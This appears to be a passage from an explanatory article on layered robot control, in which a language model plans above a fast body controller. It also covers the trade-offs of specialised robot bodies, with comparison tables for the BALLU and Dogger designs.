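Many robots in 2026 combine the two procedures. A general model, trained on language and images, interprets the instruction and chooses what to do next. Below it, a faster controller built for that robot's body moves the joints and keeps the robot steady. HITCH, which connects a language model to the Unitree G1 humanoid, works this way.

The difference in speed is a good reason for this division. A standing robot behaves roughly like a pole balanced on its end. If nothing corrects it, a small initial tilt *θ₀* grows to

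*θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/√(h/g))*

after *t* seconds, where *h* is the height of the robot's centre of mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is a function that starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. For a height of 1 metre, a tilt of 0.1 degrees hardly changes in 0.02 seconds but reaches about 26 degrees in 2 seconds. A controller that acts 50 times a second can correct the tilt while it is still tiny. A language model that takes 2 seconds to decide would find the robot already falling.

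Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, point to a similar arrangement in animals, where the spinal cord responds within milliseconds while the cortex plans over much longer periods. They recommend that robots also have several layers of control working at different speeds, and that engineers design the body and the controllers together. Their workshop report proposes this as a research direction and does not test it against other designs.

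The symbolic approach is right about much of the upper layer. Knowing that milk belongs in the fridge does not depend on the robot's legs, so an engineer can connect the same model to another robot. The emergent approach is right about the lower layer, which depends on the robot's weight, joints and motors and usually learns by trial and error, even if only in simulation. Shared policies such as OmniAct make this layer less specific to one body, but they still need input that identifies the body they are controlling.

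The link between the layers is harder to get right. If the upper model can specify only a position for the gripper, it cannot direct the robot to lean on a table for support or slide a coin to the edge before picking it up. HITCH gives its upper model more control over the body, but the model had to learn how to use that control. So a designer cannot keep all knowledge of the body in the lower layer.

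### What a specialised body costs

Bodies are slow to change. Fay and colleagues took only about 21 hours to design, build and set up a new hand, but nearly 13 of those hours went on printing and assembly. Each further copy must also be printed and assembled, whereas a program can be copied in moments. Physical limits also narrow the choice of body. If Dogger's leg segments were much shorter, a linkage would hit a motor, and if they were much longer, the front and back legs would collide.

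A new body also disrupts the controller. When the arrangement of sensors and motors changes, a network built for the old arrangement tends to fail, and retraining it is expensive, as *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes. Sharing one controller among many designs saves time but can hide how good a design is. Sinha and colleagues compared three methods of searching for a version of BALLU that could cross high obstacles in simulation. Each method evaluated 200 designs:

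| Controllers used in the search | Computing time | Highest obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A new controller for every design | 85.0 hours | 57.0 cm |
| Six controllers, each for similar designs | 27.7 hours | 40.0 cm |
| One controller for all designs | 25.7 hours | 35.1 cm |

The single controller tended to move very different bodies in similar ways, so it did not make full use of what each body could do. On ramps, however, the six controllers did as well as new controllers trained for each design, so how much sharing controllers hurts performance depends on the task.

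Skills that involve a lot of contact are especially hard to transfer to a different body, because a small change in a finger can greatly change how an object moves. A robot with an unusual body also can't make much use of data that other people have collected. Most recordings for training robot arms involve two-fingered grippers, and a policy for a gripper made from a bag of coffee grounds could learn little from them about how to hold things. A designer who chooses a standard arm gives up some mechanical advantages but can start with a trained policy.

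Finally, a body that suits one task may be worse for another. Boekel and colleagues tested each of Dogger's two special designs on the other's task, again measuring the energy saved by the physical robot:

| Design | Inspection | Carrying a load |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for inspection | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| Chosen for carrying | 13.5% | 35.7% |

Each design did best at its own task, but each used less energy than the standard design on both tasks. Specialising therefore had a modest drawback here, though the tasks involved only walking on flat ground. Designing a household robot to climb stairs, open jars and fold shirts would require much harder compromises.
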